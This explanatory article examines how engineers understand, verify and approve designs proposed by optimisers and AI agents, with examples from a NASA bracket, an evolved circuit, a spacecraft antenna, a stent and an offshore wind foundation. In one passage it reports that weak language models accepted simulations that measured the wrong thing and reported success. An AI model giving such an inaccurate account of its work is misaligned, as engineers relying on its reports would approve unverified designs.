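# Human understanding and expert review of AI-proposed engineering designs

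## How an AI-proposed design gets from request to use

Engineering design turns a need into a description exact enough to build from. For most of the profession's history, people made every important choice in that description. Checks such as calculation, review by colleagues, prototypes and official approval developed around a human designer whom others could ask to explain those choices. In an AI-proposed design, an AI system or an automated optimiser makes the main choices, whether the design is for a bracket, a circuit, a chemical plant or a piece of software. Engineers, owners and regulators still have to decide whether to build it and whether to put it to use, and there may be no one who can explain the whole design to them.

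### One bracket, from need to service

*Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) describes how engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center designed a telescope bracket both by hand and with generative design software, which proposes shapes to fit stated requirements. The telescope is part of EXCITE, a NASA balloon mission that studies planets around other stars. The bracket holds the tip/tilt assembly, a 1.35 kg unit that steers the telescope's light, to the back of the telescope.

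Someone first has to write the need down. The requirements that reach a mechanical engineer are sometimes "pretty informal", as McClelland put it on a NASA podcast. For the bracket there were six:

1. fit the four bolts of the tip/tilt assembly;
2. fit three bolts on the back of the telescope;
3. stay clear of the assembly and its light paths;
4. survive the parachute shock, at 10 times gravity vertically and 3 times sideways, with the assembly attached;
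5. have a lowest natural frequency above 100 Hz, so that the instrument's cryocooler does not set it vibrating;
6. weigh about 0.2 kg.

This list is the bracket's specification, the written statement of what a design must and must not do, and under which conditions. The fourth line means the bracket has to carry a vertical force equal to the weight of 13.5 kg. People decide what the part is for, which loads count and how much margin to leave. AI has begun to help with this work too. In create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength*, McClelland says NASA uses generative AI to break a scientific aim down into requirements for each system more quickly.

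An engineer then has to put the specification into a form that the software can use. McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* tells Goddard's engineers to mark the regions that must stay solid and the zones where no material may grow. A keep-out zone has to fill every bolt hole completely, because the software will otherwise probably close the hole. Around the bolt head, the zone should be 0.14 inches wider than the washer to leave room for a milling cutter. NASA adds that more complex builds may need space for technicians' hands. Most human designers would know to keep a bolt hole open without being told. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, call such things latent requirements, which seem obvious to people, are hard to express, and may be lost when an AI system does the designing.

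The next step is to produce candidate designs. A designer and a structural analyst spent two days on the manual version. They joined two flat plates with ribs, found the result too heavy, cut pockets into it, and then tuned the pockets for stiffness. Their fourth attempt, a radically different shape, met the requirements but would have been hard to mill or 3D print. For the software version, one engineer spent about half an hour entering the requirements into Autodesk's Fusion 360, asking for the stiffest possible part at 0.2 kg. The software ran for about an hour and produced one design for milling and one for printing. These reached natural frequencies of 740 and 885 Hz per kilogram of bracket, against 240 for the third manual design. McClelland developed and advocates the process, and he compared it with one pair of engineers on one part, so the threefold gain is more an illustration than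 a measurement. The example shows the division of labour more clearly, with people setting the goal, material and manufacturing method and the software producing the shape.

Engineers predict a design's physical behaviour, such as stress or flow, with a solver, a program that computes it from a model of the design. For structures, the usual method is finite-element analysis, which divides the geometry into a mesh of small pieces and computes stresses, displacements, natural frequencies and the loads at which members buckle. Much of verification, which is checking that a design meets its specification, can become routine. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) lists requirements in a table of quantities and thresholds, such as a tube diameter of 25.4 mm or a buckling load at least 1.5 times the applied load.

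Validation checks more broadly whether the design meets the needs of its users and the public, which the specification may have missed. Suppose the cryocooler actually vibrates at 130 Hz, but the team wrote the fifth line of the specification believing that everything above 100 Hz was safe. The bracket could then pass all six lines and still spoil the observations. AI agents can now build the mesh, run the solver and read the results, but a person still has to decide which loads to apply and how far to trust the model.

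After analysis, the design should ideally get an independent review by qualified people who did not produce it and do not depend on those who did. At Goddard, separate groups commonly handle design, analysis and manufacturing. McClelland says generative design improves safety by removing the handovers between these groups, since mistakes creep in at each one. That is plausible, though each handover also meant that someone else looked at the part. AI can do some of the reviewing. In *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026) would let reviewer agents comment on qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether a piping layout will be easy to maintain. They treat the comments as evidence for a human reviewer, because an agent that runs on the same model as the designing agent is not truly independent.

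The next step is to make the part, using instructions that software writes for the milling machine or printer. According to NASA (2023), encoding the requirements takes about an hour, generating designs takes another hour, and manufacturing takes from a day to three weeks, so manufacturing now takes most of the time. People decide what to test and what result would count as a failure.

The Goddard team had four versions of the bracket made and vibration-tested three. The lowest natural frequency was within 3% of the solver's prediction. The parts generally failed at loads more than 200% above the predicted ones, an error on the safe side. But the solver had also ranked the printed parts as stronger than the milled one, and the milled part was clearly stronger in the load test, so an engineer choosing by predicted strength alone would have picked a weaker bracket. McClelland suspects the material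 data, which for the printed alloys came from manufacturers' data sheets.

Approving a design involves considering its hazards, which are the ways it could cause harm. For example, the bracket might crack when the parachute opens and release the assembly. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. On an uncrewed balloon, the crack would mean losing an instrument, but in a bracket that holds a lamp over a pavement, it could kill someone. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One for the bracket would include the solver results, the vibration and load tests, the material certificates, and some reason to believe that the parachute shock stays below 10 times gravity.

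Language models can draft such documents, but people still decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and the law often makes a particular person or firm responsible for that decision. A licensed engineer in responsible charge is accountable for the work he or she seals, and Göpfert and colleagues note that manufacturers must ensure their products comply with safety rules.

Parts from Goddard's process have gone into balloon observatories, space weather monitors and space telescopes, according to Popular Science's *NASA is using AI to help design lighter parts*. The process continues after a design enters service, since experience in use can show that the specification was wrong. For chemical plants, Schweidtmann and Demeyer want every lesson that operators learn to lead to a new, traceable change request, which an engineer must again authorise.

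### Three kinds of AI designer

The software in the bracket story is an optimiser, which searches a space of designs that a person has defined in advance. Its core method, topology optimisation, computes the stresses in the permitted material, removes the material that carries little load, and repeats. It does not learn from earlier designs, and some engineers would hesitate to call it AI. Other optimisers keep the layout of a part and shift its surface in small steps.

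Of the systems that propose designs, optimisers have the longest record in real products. *New AI “copilot” helps engineers design better structures* (Winn, 2026) mentions parts for ultralight aircraft, antennas and Formula 1 cars. Topology optimisation has some use in the car and aerospace industries but much less in buildings and bridges, partly because design engineers there need to know that they can trust the output. Some finished designs are also impractical, with eight or more beams meeting at a single point. Winn describes a system from MIT researchers that is meant to address both problems. While the optimiser is still running, the system shows the engineer the regions that a person would most likely want to change. It adds about 15 seconds to the design time.

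A generative model instead learns from existing designs and outputs new geometry, or a circuit, from a description in words or pictures. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the public collections for mechanical parts hold only a few tens of thousands of computer-aided design (CAD) models, mostly simple and without the information on loads that an engineer would need. Researchers have mostly scored the output by how closely its shape matches a reference, which is a poor guide to whether the design works. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* points out that a design can match closely and still have a bolt pattern that is a millimetre off, or a member that buckles at a quarter of its rated load.

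Grabowski (2026), in *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot*, writes of an industry that has "exploded" with assistants and text-to-geometry generators, and asks which are worth using. The large vendors offer more modest tools. For the 2027 release of its CAD program Creo, PTC lists concept images from a written prompt, suggested constraints for sketches, and automatic placement of bolts, nuts and washers. These features help with sketching and drafting, but an engineer still makes the design.

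Language-model agents go further, because they run the engineering tools themselves. An agent plans, calls a CAD program or a solver, reads the output and tries again. Berger and colleagues gave a team of such agents the supports, forces and permitted space for an aluminium part and asked for a safety factor between 2 and 5, meaning that the metal's yield strength is two to five times the highest stress in the part. The agents met this target in 49 of 83 designs when they received finite-element results, and in 6 of 27 when they had only pictures of the part. They used models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than the success rate.

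In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) report that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has since redesigned a harder part, a magnesium stent (a tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open). The agent could set about 1650 values in the CAD model and run up to 15 simulations. It lowered the chosen measure of strain by 32%, while Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser with the same starting design and simulation limit, lowered it by 10%. The researchers acknowledge that an expert might get a better result from Tosca with a different set-up, and they ran the agent on the stent only twice.

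People had written the simulation set-up, the objective, the limits and the list of adjustable values. They deliberately gave the agent no control over the set-up. In a simpler trial where language models had to write the set-up, the weakest models accepted simulations that ran but measured something other than what was intended, and reported success.

The stent also illustrates the difference between verification and validation. To save time, the simulation that scored the designs left out crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto its balloon. A colleague of the researchers then ran one of the agent's earlier designs through a fuller model that included crimping and material damage. The design's crowns, the bends where strain concentrates, were still less strained than the original's, by 14%. But the design took about 16% more force to crimp, and facing crowns touched when the stent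 was fully squeezed. The specification set no limit on crimping force, so the agent was not required to keep it low.

Commercial versions arrived in autumn 2026. Neural Concept's *MCP Bridge* (2026) lets agents operate CATIA, NX, ANSA, HyperMesh and Abaqus, which manufacturers use to draw, mesh and simulate parts. Automation World's *Siemens Integrates Agentic AI Into Additive Manufacturing To Enable Adaptive Production* describes a workflow for robot grippers. The user specifies the object and the task, and an agent selects a gripper type, adapts its geometry, simulates it and prepares it for 3D printing. PTC has introduced agents with permission controls and audit trails, and describes engineers as "making the final call".

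All of this comes from the sellers, and it shows what a customer can buy but doesn't establish that agent-designed parts are in service. Schweidtmann and Demeyer report faster design iterations in early industrial pilots on plant engineering, but add that such a demonstration is still far from a design ready for construction. Demeyer founded a company that develops this kind of software, so that caution deserves more weight than the report of faster iterations.

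### Why a good score is not enough

Engineers keep a design because it scored best among many candidates, whereas a prediction is about a case already chosen. If each score is a candidate's real merit plus some error, the winner tends to be one whose error raised its score. A longer search finds more of these errors, including faults in the scoring itself. For example, a stent can meet a limit on percentage shortening simply by being longer.

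A high score from the tool that guided the search is therefore weak evidence on its own, and people need other grounds for relying on the design. They have to work out how much of it somebody must understand, what reviewers and tests can establish about a design found this way, and how anyone would know what they had missed. Some risk will remain, and someone has to judge whether it is worth taking on behalf of people who may never have heard of the part.

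## What it means to understand a design, and how much is needed

When engineers say that nobody understands a design, they may mean that nobody knows what it does, why it works, when it will stop working, or what would happen if someone changed it. A person can know one of these without knowing the others, and each has a different use.

### Four things called understanding

Knowing what a design does means knowing its external behaviour. For the Goddard telescope bracket, this means knowing that it meets the six lines of its specification. With this knowledge alone, an engineer can write a test for the part, connect it to neighbouring parts and compare it with an alternative design.

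Knowing why a design works means being able to trace its behaviour to the parts and physics that produce it. For the bracket, this includes knowing which member carries the vertical shock and which ones keep it stiff. An engineer who knows why a design works can predict how it will behave in untested conditions, reuse the idea elsewhere, and notice when a design succeeds for a bad reason.

Knowing when a design will fail means knowing the loads, temperatures, ages and inputs at which it stops doing its job, and how it behaves after that. Engineers need this knowledge to set operating limits and inspection intervals and to plan backups. They can often get it by experiment, as the Goddard team did when it loaded its brackets until they failed.

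Knowing how to change a design safely means knowing which features depend on which others. If the supplier stops making the bracket's alloy, or the instrument gains a fifth bolt, an engineer who knows these dependencies can change the bracket and recheck only what the change affects. Anyone else has to treat the changed bracket as a new design.

An explanation of why a design works helps with the other tasks that call for understanding it, which is probably why engineers tend to treat having one as real understanding. But some of those tasks can be done without an explanation. Tests can locate a failure that no one can explain, and if new designs are easy enough to produce, engineers can run the search again instead of learning how to modify the old one.

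### Three unfamiliar designs

The best-known opaque design is a small circuit from the University of Sussex, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells change function and connections when software rewrites the chip's memory. The circuit could use only a 10 × 10-cell corner of the chip. It had no clock, and each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones it had to time. Many people thought the task was impossible.

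Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts from random designs, scores them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that set the cells and their connections. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and calculated

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts) |

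Here i is the output voltage added up over one burst, and k₁ and k₂ are almost equal constants, chosen so that a circuit that only copied its input would score zero. A circuit scores higher the larger the gap between its average outputs for the two tones, regardless of how it produces that gap. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations of 50 circuits each, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

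Thompson then tested which cells mattered by fixing cells at constant values and checking whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Several of these had no chain of connections to the output. One cell's output was connected to nothing, yet fixing that cell ruined the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

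The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked between about 26°C and 36°C, the range the chip had been exposed to during the search. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. The best circuit scored about 7% lower when moved to another region of the same chip, and it also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

Later probing showed that the unconnected cells sit beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and that they affect the delays. But the core of the mechanism is still not understood. The circuit goes completely still while its input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse it responds to how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips behaved this way. Although the probing did not explain why the circuit works, it established that every high half-cycle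 resets the whole circuit to one stable state, so it is very unlikely to drift into misbehaviour after months of normal operation.

This circuit was a demonstration, so nobody had to approve it for use. But nobody understood it well enough to adapt it by reasoning. When it did worse in the new region of the chip, Thompson restored perfect performance there by running the search for another 100 generations.

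Ten years later, NASA put into service an antenna that Linden, Hornby and colleagues had evolved for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which flew three satellites about half a metre across. The requirements set how strongly the antenna had to radiate in each direction and how much power it could reflect at the transmitting and receiving frequencies. It also had to have a mass below 165 g and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide. The software simulated each candidate's radio behaviour and multiplied three penalties: one for reflected power, one for falling short of the required strength, and one for the number of directions below the minimum. It searched for the design with the smallest product.

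The antenna looked like a bent paper clip, and the team thought an expert would probably not have designed it. Unlike the Sussex circuit, it involved no unexplained physics. A simulator could compute how it radiated, and the engineers understood this type of antenna well enough to say when it would fail. While the first antenna was going through flight qualification, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, where the antenna also had to radiate almost straight up. The engineers knew that an antenna with four identical arms can't do this, because its symmetry leaves a dead spot directly overhead. They switched to a single arm, ruled out branches because branching wires had been hard to make precisely, and changed the scoring.

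The team had a new design within a month, without anyone working out which bends of the old wire to move. Lohn, Hornby and Linden report in *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* that the team built and tested prototypes of two new designs and that the mission approved one of them. The approved antenna met the requirements in a radio test chamber at Goddard and went into orbit in March 2006. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of conventional antennas from a contractor reached 38% efficiency, while a pair of evolved ones reached 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, compared with five for the conventional one. These figures come from the people who built the system, but the chamber test and the flight are solid evidence. The antenna's strange shape does not appear to have caused the mission any problems.

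More recent examples come from radio-frequency chips, which handle the signals in phones and radar. These chips combine ordinary circuits with metal structures, such as antennas, resonators and signal splitters, that guide electromagnetic waves. Karahan, Liu and colleagues write in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (*Nature Communications*, 2024) that designers normally start from hand-crafted circuit layouts and known templates for the metal. Their method at Princeton works backwards from the desired behaviour and uses deep learning to find a structure in minutes. In related work on antennas, *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta divide a surface into small elements so that the search can reach almost any shape. They say they are looking for "non-intuitive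 designs".

Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the group, said of its random-looking structures that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," in a statement carried by Wireless Design Online (2025). The remark is too sweeping if it covers all four kinds of understanding. The group specifies what each structure should do, and a solver can predict how a given piece of metal will behave because the physics of electromagnetic waves is well known. But people can't explain why a particular arrangement of metal works, so they don't know which patches they could safely move.

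The argument for accepting the designs is that they perform well. *Deep learning based inverse designed millimeter wave passives* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a power amplifier that handles signals of several gigabits per second. The problems caused by not understanding a design would mostly appear later, for instance when a factory changes its process and someone has to work out why a chip no longer meets its specification. None of the group's papers estimates how serious those problems would be.

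USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a newer method that uses guided random search and no training data. It uses several layers of metal where the Princeton designs used one, and the school credits the extra layers for much of its chips' better performance and smaller size. Each added layer also gives an engineer more to explain. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* claims that its devices keep working well despite small variations in manufacturing. If that is true, it matters more for deployment than an explanation of the shapes would, because it concerns when the devices fail. Both accounts are university publicity, so the performance claims need independent measurement.

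### How much understanding to require

Some engineers hold that people should understand a design before they adopt it. The computer scientist Tony Hoare made this case for software in his 1980 Turing Award lecture. He argued that a designer can make a program simple enough that it clearly has no faults, or so complicated that any faults are hard to see, and that simplicity is much harder to achieve. The design rules of digital electronics reflect a similar view. Thompson explains that nobody can design a circuit on paper while keeping track of every electrical interaction on the chip. Designers therefore break the system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts affect each other, and repeat the process at higher levels. The great advantage of understanding a design is that a reviewer can find faults that no test happened to trigger.

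But the rules exclude designs that might be better. Thompson thought his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would have needed, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong. He came close to the opposite position, that performance alone should decide, and in his experiment he judged circuits only by their overall behaviour. To get circuits that engineers could use, he proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, rather than relying on one good score from one chip. He admitted that even this might not work, because no one can test a circuit under every combination of conditions.

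That admission points to the main weakness of relying on performance. A search has to score thousands of candidates, so each test is short, and some simple electronic systems run normally for a long time before abruptly changing behaviour. Tests using half-second bursts of sound would never reveal such a change. Longer testing helps, but there are limits to what any amount of it can establish about rare failures.

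A middle position is that people should understand a design in proportion to the consequences of its failure. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this view. It reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a conference in Germany in July 2026. Software architects decide how to divide a system into components and how those components depend on each other, and AI agents now propose and carry out such decisions. One participant described an agent that split part of a system into a separate service after a short exchange.

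The group agreed that the effort put into checking should depend on criticality, which one participant defined as uncertainty combined with the cost of change. Another would accept things they did not fully understand "if I can estimate that the blast radius is more or less [bounded]". People became more careful as a change got closer to production and to a database with millions of users. Participants compared the AI to a subcontractor whose work one checks with the usual tests and code analysis. On this view, an architect need not examine the inside of a component if it is well contained and its properties can be measured from outside.

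This is evidence of what some practitioners think, but weak evidence of whether their approach prevents failures. Of the 18 participants who completed a questionnaire, 12 were academics, and only five rated themselves proficient or expert in architecture.

The rule is also harder to apply than it sounds, because estimating how far the damage from a failure could spread already requires some understanding of the design. Any claim that the damage would be contained therefore has to be checked too. In the Sussex circuit, for example, an engineer who looked only at the wiring would have wrongly concluded that the unconnected cells could not affect the output.

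Participants also raised the problem of "cognitive debt", their term for the loss of knowledge that builds up as people accept AI-assisted decisions they haven't fully thought through. Each acceptance may be reasonable given what is at stake, but after a hundred of them, the team may no longer understand the system well enough to judge the next proposal or to tell which components have become critical. A rule applied to one decision at a time will miss this loss. One participant also worried that an architect who accepts the AI's working solution without studying the problem may never learn how many other solutions there were.

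The history of engineering counts against requiring people always to know why something works. In 1906 the metallurgist Alfred Wilm discovered that an aluminium alloy grew harder in the days after he quenched it. Zeppelin builders were using the alloy, duralumin, during the First World War, but X-ray evidence of the tiny clusters of atoms that cause the hardening came only in 1938. From the 1850s August Wöhler studied metal fatigue by loading railway axles repeatedly until they broke and recording how many cycles they survived at each level of stress. His results gave designers usable limits decades before anyone had a good account of how cracks start and grow.

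These cases give less support to accepting designs on performance alone than they might seem to. Wöhler learned when axles would fail by breaking them on purpose, not just by observing that they worked. Duralumin was one material that manufacturers produced in quantity, so engineers could learn about some pieces by testing others, and experience accumulated from thousands of parts. An AI-proposed design may be the only one of its kind, and its record applies only in part to the different shape produced for the next request.

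Past performance can also mislead designers when they move beyond the conditions that produced it. Before 1940, suspension bridges had been getting lighter and more slender, with good results. Then the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted until it broke in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, four months after the bridge opened. The designers correctly understood how the bridge carried its own weight and traffic, but they did not account for the way wind could twist the deck.

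Proportionate understanding is therefore the most defensible of the three positions, but its advocates should say what kind of understanding they mean. Every user needs to know what a design does. If its failure could injure someone or take down a large system, people also need to know when it will fail, which they can often learn by testing it to destruction. Knowing why it works is essential when the design will meet conditions outside the tested range, as the Tacoma bridge did. Knowing how to change it matters when people will repair or extend it for years, as they do with most buildings and software, but matters less for an antenna on a mission planned to last three months.

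### Making designs easier to understand

One way engineers can make a design easier to understand is to restrict the search to designs of a familiar kind. The ST5 team did this when it asked for a single wire without branches, although its aim was to make the antenna easier to build. In *Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas* (2026), a neural network and an evolutionary algorithm search only for symmetric layouts. This restriction is meant to make the search efficient, but it also means that an engineer who understands one part of the layout understands its mirror image too.

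Modular constraints go further by forcing a design into parts with defined functions and limited connections. A reviewer can then study one part at a time, and an engineer can replace a part without revisiting the whole design. The software architects relied on this containment. Such constraints may rule out the best designs, and they may also make good ones harder to reach, because a search by small random changes may not work well with structures that suit human designers. The Sussex circuit needed so few cells partly because nothing forced it to be modular.

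Another approach is to leave the search unconstrained and simplify the result, as Thompson did with his own circuit. He traced every path that led to the output and discarded the rest, which removed about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one at a constant value, and kept the change if the score held. For certain cells in one corner, each fix lowered the score too little for the program to detect, but the combined loss was obvious. Thompson had to finish by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. An engineer who strips small members from an optimised bracket could miss a cumulative loss in the same way, and should recheck the whole part at the end as well as after each removal. Early designs from the search can also help, since a crude ancestor sometimes shows the working principle more clearly than the final version.

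A design is also easier to understand when it comes as an instance of a general rule. Suppose software designed brackets by producing a short program that takes the span and the load and returns a suitable shape. An engineer could read the program, see what stays the same as the span grows, and test it on cases where she already knows the answer. The physicist Mario Krenn's group has done this for quantum experiments, using a language model to write code that generates an experimental layout for every state in a family of quantum states. The code is readable, so a physicist can look for the principle in it. This works only where a family of problems shares a pattern, and a rule that holds for the small cases someone has checked may fail for larger ones.

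People can also intervene while the search is running. Chandler's *Integrating humans with AI in structural design* describes a method by Dat Ha and Josephine Carstensen at MIT that pauses a topology optimiser and shows the engineer the half-formed structure. The engineer marks a region and asks for thicker or thinner features there, and the optimiser continues with that instruction. In one test beam, the researchers noticed and marked a place that might fail early. The optimiser then removed a strut and strengthened others, and the final beam was better.

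Carstensen says that ten minutes with a few interventions gives a much better result than quick automated design. She doesn't claim that it beats the most rigorous methods, which model the physics more fully and can take seven hours. Neither this account nor Winn's account of the related MIT system reports testing whether the engineers understood the finished structure any better. They would at least know the reasons for the features they had asked for, and they had a chance to object to a weak spot that the optimiser's objective did not cover. But the method depends on the engineer recognising a problem by looking at a shape, and that skill may not carry over to shapes unlike any she has seen.

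### Does seeing a design help people choose?

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, tested how looking at designs affects people's choices among them. The participants were 156 students at a US university, of whom 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 were taking an engineering design course. Each person worked through three problems, such as choosing a drone that could carry at least 10 kg of equipment to monitor wildfires. The problems offered 2, 8 and 16 candidates, all from an AI design system.

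Participants judged each set of candidates under three conditions: with an interactive 3D rendering of each drone, with its performance figures in a table and a chart, and with both. The figures came from a flight simulator and included hover time, maximum lift and cost. The researchers defined the best design as the one closest to the ideal on hover time, two measures of lift, and cost, all weighted equally. The table gives the share of the 160 responses that picked this design. There were slightly more responses than the stated number of participants.

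| Candidates | Picking at random | Renderings only | Figures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11% | 97% | 64% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1% | 48% | 30% |
| 16 | 6% | 1% | 41% | 24% |

With renderings alone, people did much worse than random choice. They also made worse choices with both figures and renderings than with figures alone. This difference was statistically significant for the students on all three problems and for the hobbyists on two.

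People avoided drones that looked odd. In the problem with two candidates, the better drone hovered for twice as long, lifted nearly twice as much and cost less, but its propellers sat on a different level from its body. Of the 155 responses that favoured it when people saw only the figures, 55 changed to the conventional six-propeller drone when people also saw the renderings. One student wrote of a drone with the best figures, "I don't think it would actually work in real life".

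The scoring favoured the figures condition, because the researchers computed the best design almost entirely from numbers that participants could read in that condition. The result therefore does not by itself show that engineers should hide the picture. The instructions also told participants to consider crosswinds and anything else that the simulator might have missed. A lopsided drone may really be harder to maintain or may vibrate more, but the scoring would have counted someone who rejected it for those reasons as wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the renderings may have biased people towards familiar shapes, or may have conveyed something true that the figures left out.

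They suggest that design tools let people compare the figures before showing them the renderings. That seems sensible under either reading, since an engineer who then changes her mind has to work out what she saw in the picture that changed it. If she suspects the drone might be unstable in a crosswind, she can test that, but if it only looks wrong to her, she has no good reason to give up twice the hover time. To find out how often the students' suspicions were right, someone would have to build and fly the drones.

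## Checking a design by simulation, rules and proof

Building and flying every odd-looking drone would take a long time, so engineers start with checks a computer can run. These come in four layers: checks on files and geometry, physical simulation, limits from codes and standards, and formal proof.

### Four layers of automated checks

File and geometry checks take the design itself as input and return a list of defects. A program can confirm that a file follows its format, that a solid has no gaps in its surface, and that no two parts occupy the same space. It can also check that documents agree. For example, Schweidtmann and Demeyer note that a valve on a chemical plant's piping diagram should also appear in the instrument list and the 3D model. If a check finds that a pipe crosses a walkway, an agent can reroute the pipe and run the check again. These checks don't establish that the design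 works, since a pipe with walls half the required thickness will pass if every file gives the same thickness.

Physical simulation needs more input: the geometry, materials, supports and loads. A solver then calculates quantities such as stress, motion or pressure. The results don't account for loads the user left out or effects missing from the solver's equations, and most solvers cover only part of the physics. For example, rerouting a pipe changes its pressure drop, which can change how hard the pump must work and how large a control valve should be. A stress calculation on the pipe would not show either change.

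Code checks compare the solver's results with limits engineers have agreed in advance. For a steel member, the result is often a unity check, which is the calculated load divided by the load the code permits. The member fails if this ratio is above 1.0. Fatigue rules limit how much of a joint's life waves or traffic may use up. With a safety factor of 3 and a design life of 25 years, the calculated life must be at least 75 years. Any error in the simulation carries over into the code check. The rules come from experience with familiar structures, so an unusual design may fail in a way that no rule covers.

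A formal proof shows that a mathematical model of a system has a desired property in every case the model allows, including cases that no simulation tried. The proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. Engineers have proved properties of some software and chips, but seldom of physical designs.

Schweidtmann and Demeyer want every proposed change to come with a record of which checks ran and which did not. They also warn that an error in a shared check could spread to many designs. A faulty program passes the same fault every time it runs, while a human reviewer's mistake usually affects one project.

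### A floating foundation for a wind turbine

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, combined the first three layers in a system that designed a floating steel foundation for a 20 MW offshore wind turbine. A language model runs the process, and conventional engineering programs do the calculations. The system works through these steps:

1. The language model turns written requirements, such as the owner's wishes, the sea conditions and the relevant rules, into a structured specification.
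2. A topology optimiser, starting from a published reference platform, looks for the stiffest structure with a given mass. It can put material back as well as remove it.
3. The system enlarges the result for the bigger turbine. It keeps vertical dimensions fixed and multiplies horizontal ones by roughly √(target power / original power), so going from 5 MW to 20 MW would double them. It then adjusts this factor to save steel while keeping the platform's tilt under full wind thrust to 5° or less.
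4. Another optimiser sets the diameters and wall thicknesses of the tubes. It looks for the lightest foundation that stays within limits on tilt, strength, fatigue and natural frequency.
5. A solver called Zwind simulates the foundation, turbine, moorings and control system together in wind and waves.
6. The system produces drawings and a report, and a module called the Automated Reviewer scores the design.

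After each phase, the language model receives the solver's logs and a set of measurements. If a program has failed or a measurement breaks a limit, the system picks from a fixed list of corrections, such as rebuilding a distorted mesh or changing the dimensions of an overstressed tube, and repeats the phase. The search ends when no repeats are pending, the size optimiser has stopped finding improvements, the design violates no structural limit, and the Automated Reviewer gives it a high enough score.

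Yu and colleagues compared the result with TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration unit that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The new design uses 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt against TuQiang's 278, a saving of 8.1%, or 450 tonnes for the whole foundation. The estimated capital cost is also 8.1% lower, at ¥18,197 per kilowatt against ¥19,800. Because the percentages match, the cost estimate was probably derived from the steel weight, in which case the two savings are not independent results.

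The comparison doesn't show that a few months of computing replaced two years of work by 200 people. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation co-wrote the paper, and the project supplied design and site information. The new design is also at an earlier stage. The system doesn't produce weld maps or plans for lifting parts in the yard, and it handles manufacturing limits only approximately, through its prompt. Structures often gain weight when engineers work out such details, so some of the weight saving may disappear.

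### What the Automated Reviewer's score predicts

The Automated Reviewer gives each design between 0 and 100 points on five qualities and combines them:

S = 0.15 × capacity + 0.30 × steel use + 0.25 × cost + 0.15 × constructability + 0.15 × fatigue life

A design passes if S is at least 85 and none of the five parts is below 60. Yu and colleagues call this threshold "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment". If they were right, the system could screen thousands of designs in a few minutes each, and its users could trust that the designs it kept would win approval.

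The weights make this doubtful. A design that gets full marks on capacity, steel and cost, but only 60 on constructability and fatigue life, scores 15 + 30 + 25 + 9 + 9 = 88 and passes comfortably. A design that gets 60 on steel and cost and full marks on everything else scores 15 + 18 + 15 + 15 + 15 = 78 and fails. A regulator concerned with safety would probably prefer the second foundation, which is more expensive but has a better fatigue score.

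The design that scored 88 would also have to meet separate structural limits on strength, stability and fatigue before the search could end. Safety depends mostly on these limits, while the score mainly shows which of the designs that meet them are more economical.

The choice of 85 has a similar problem. Yu and colleagues calibrated the score on 11 real floating wind projects, and 85 is the 90th percentile among reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine out of ten approved projects scored lower. The threshold therefore can't mark the boundary between approval and rejection, though it may be a good way to pick strong candidates.

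As further evidence, the researchers scored the same projects again using published classification rules. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.717, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the researchers did both scorings themselves, so the comparison shows how well one of their methods matches another. The sample is also small. If the correlation is based on 11 projects, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Yu and colleagues also report "high agreement" for 89% of projects, but no whole number out of 11 gives 89%. The percentage would fit 49 of the 55 scores on individual qualities.

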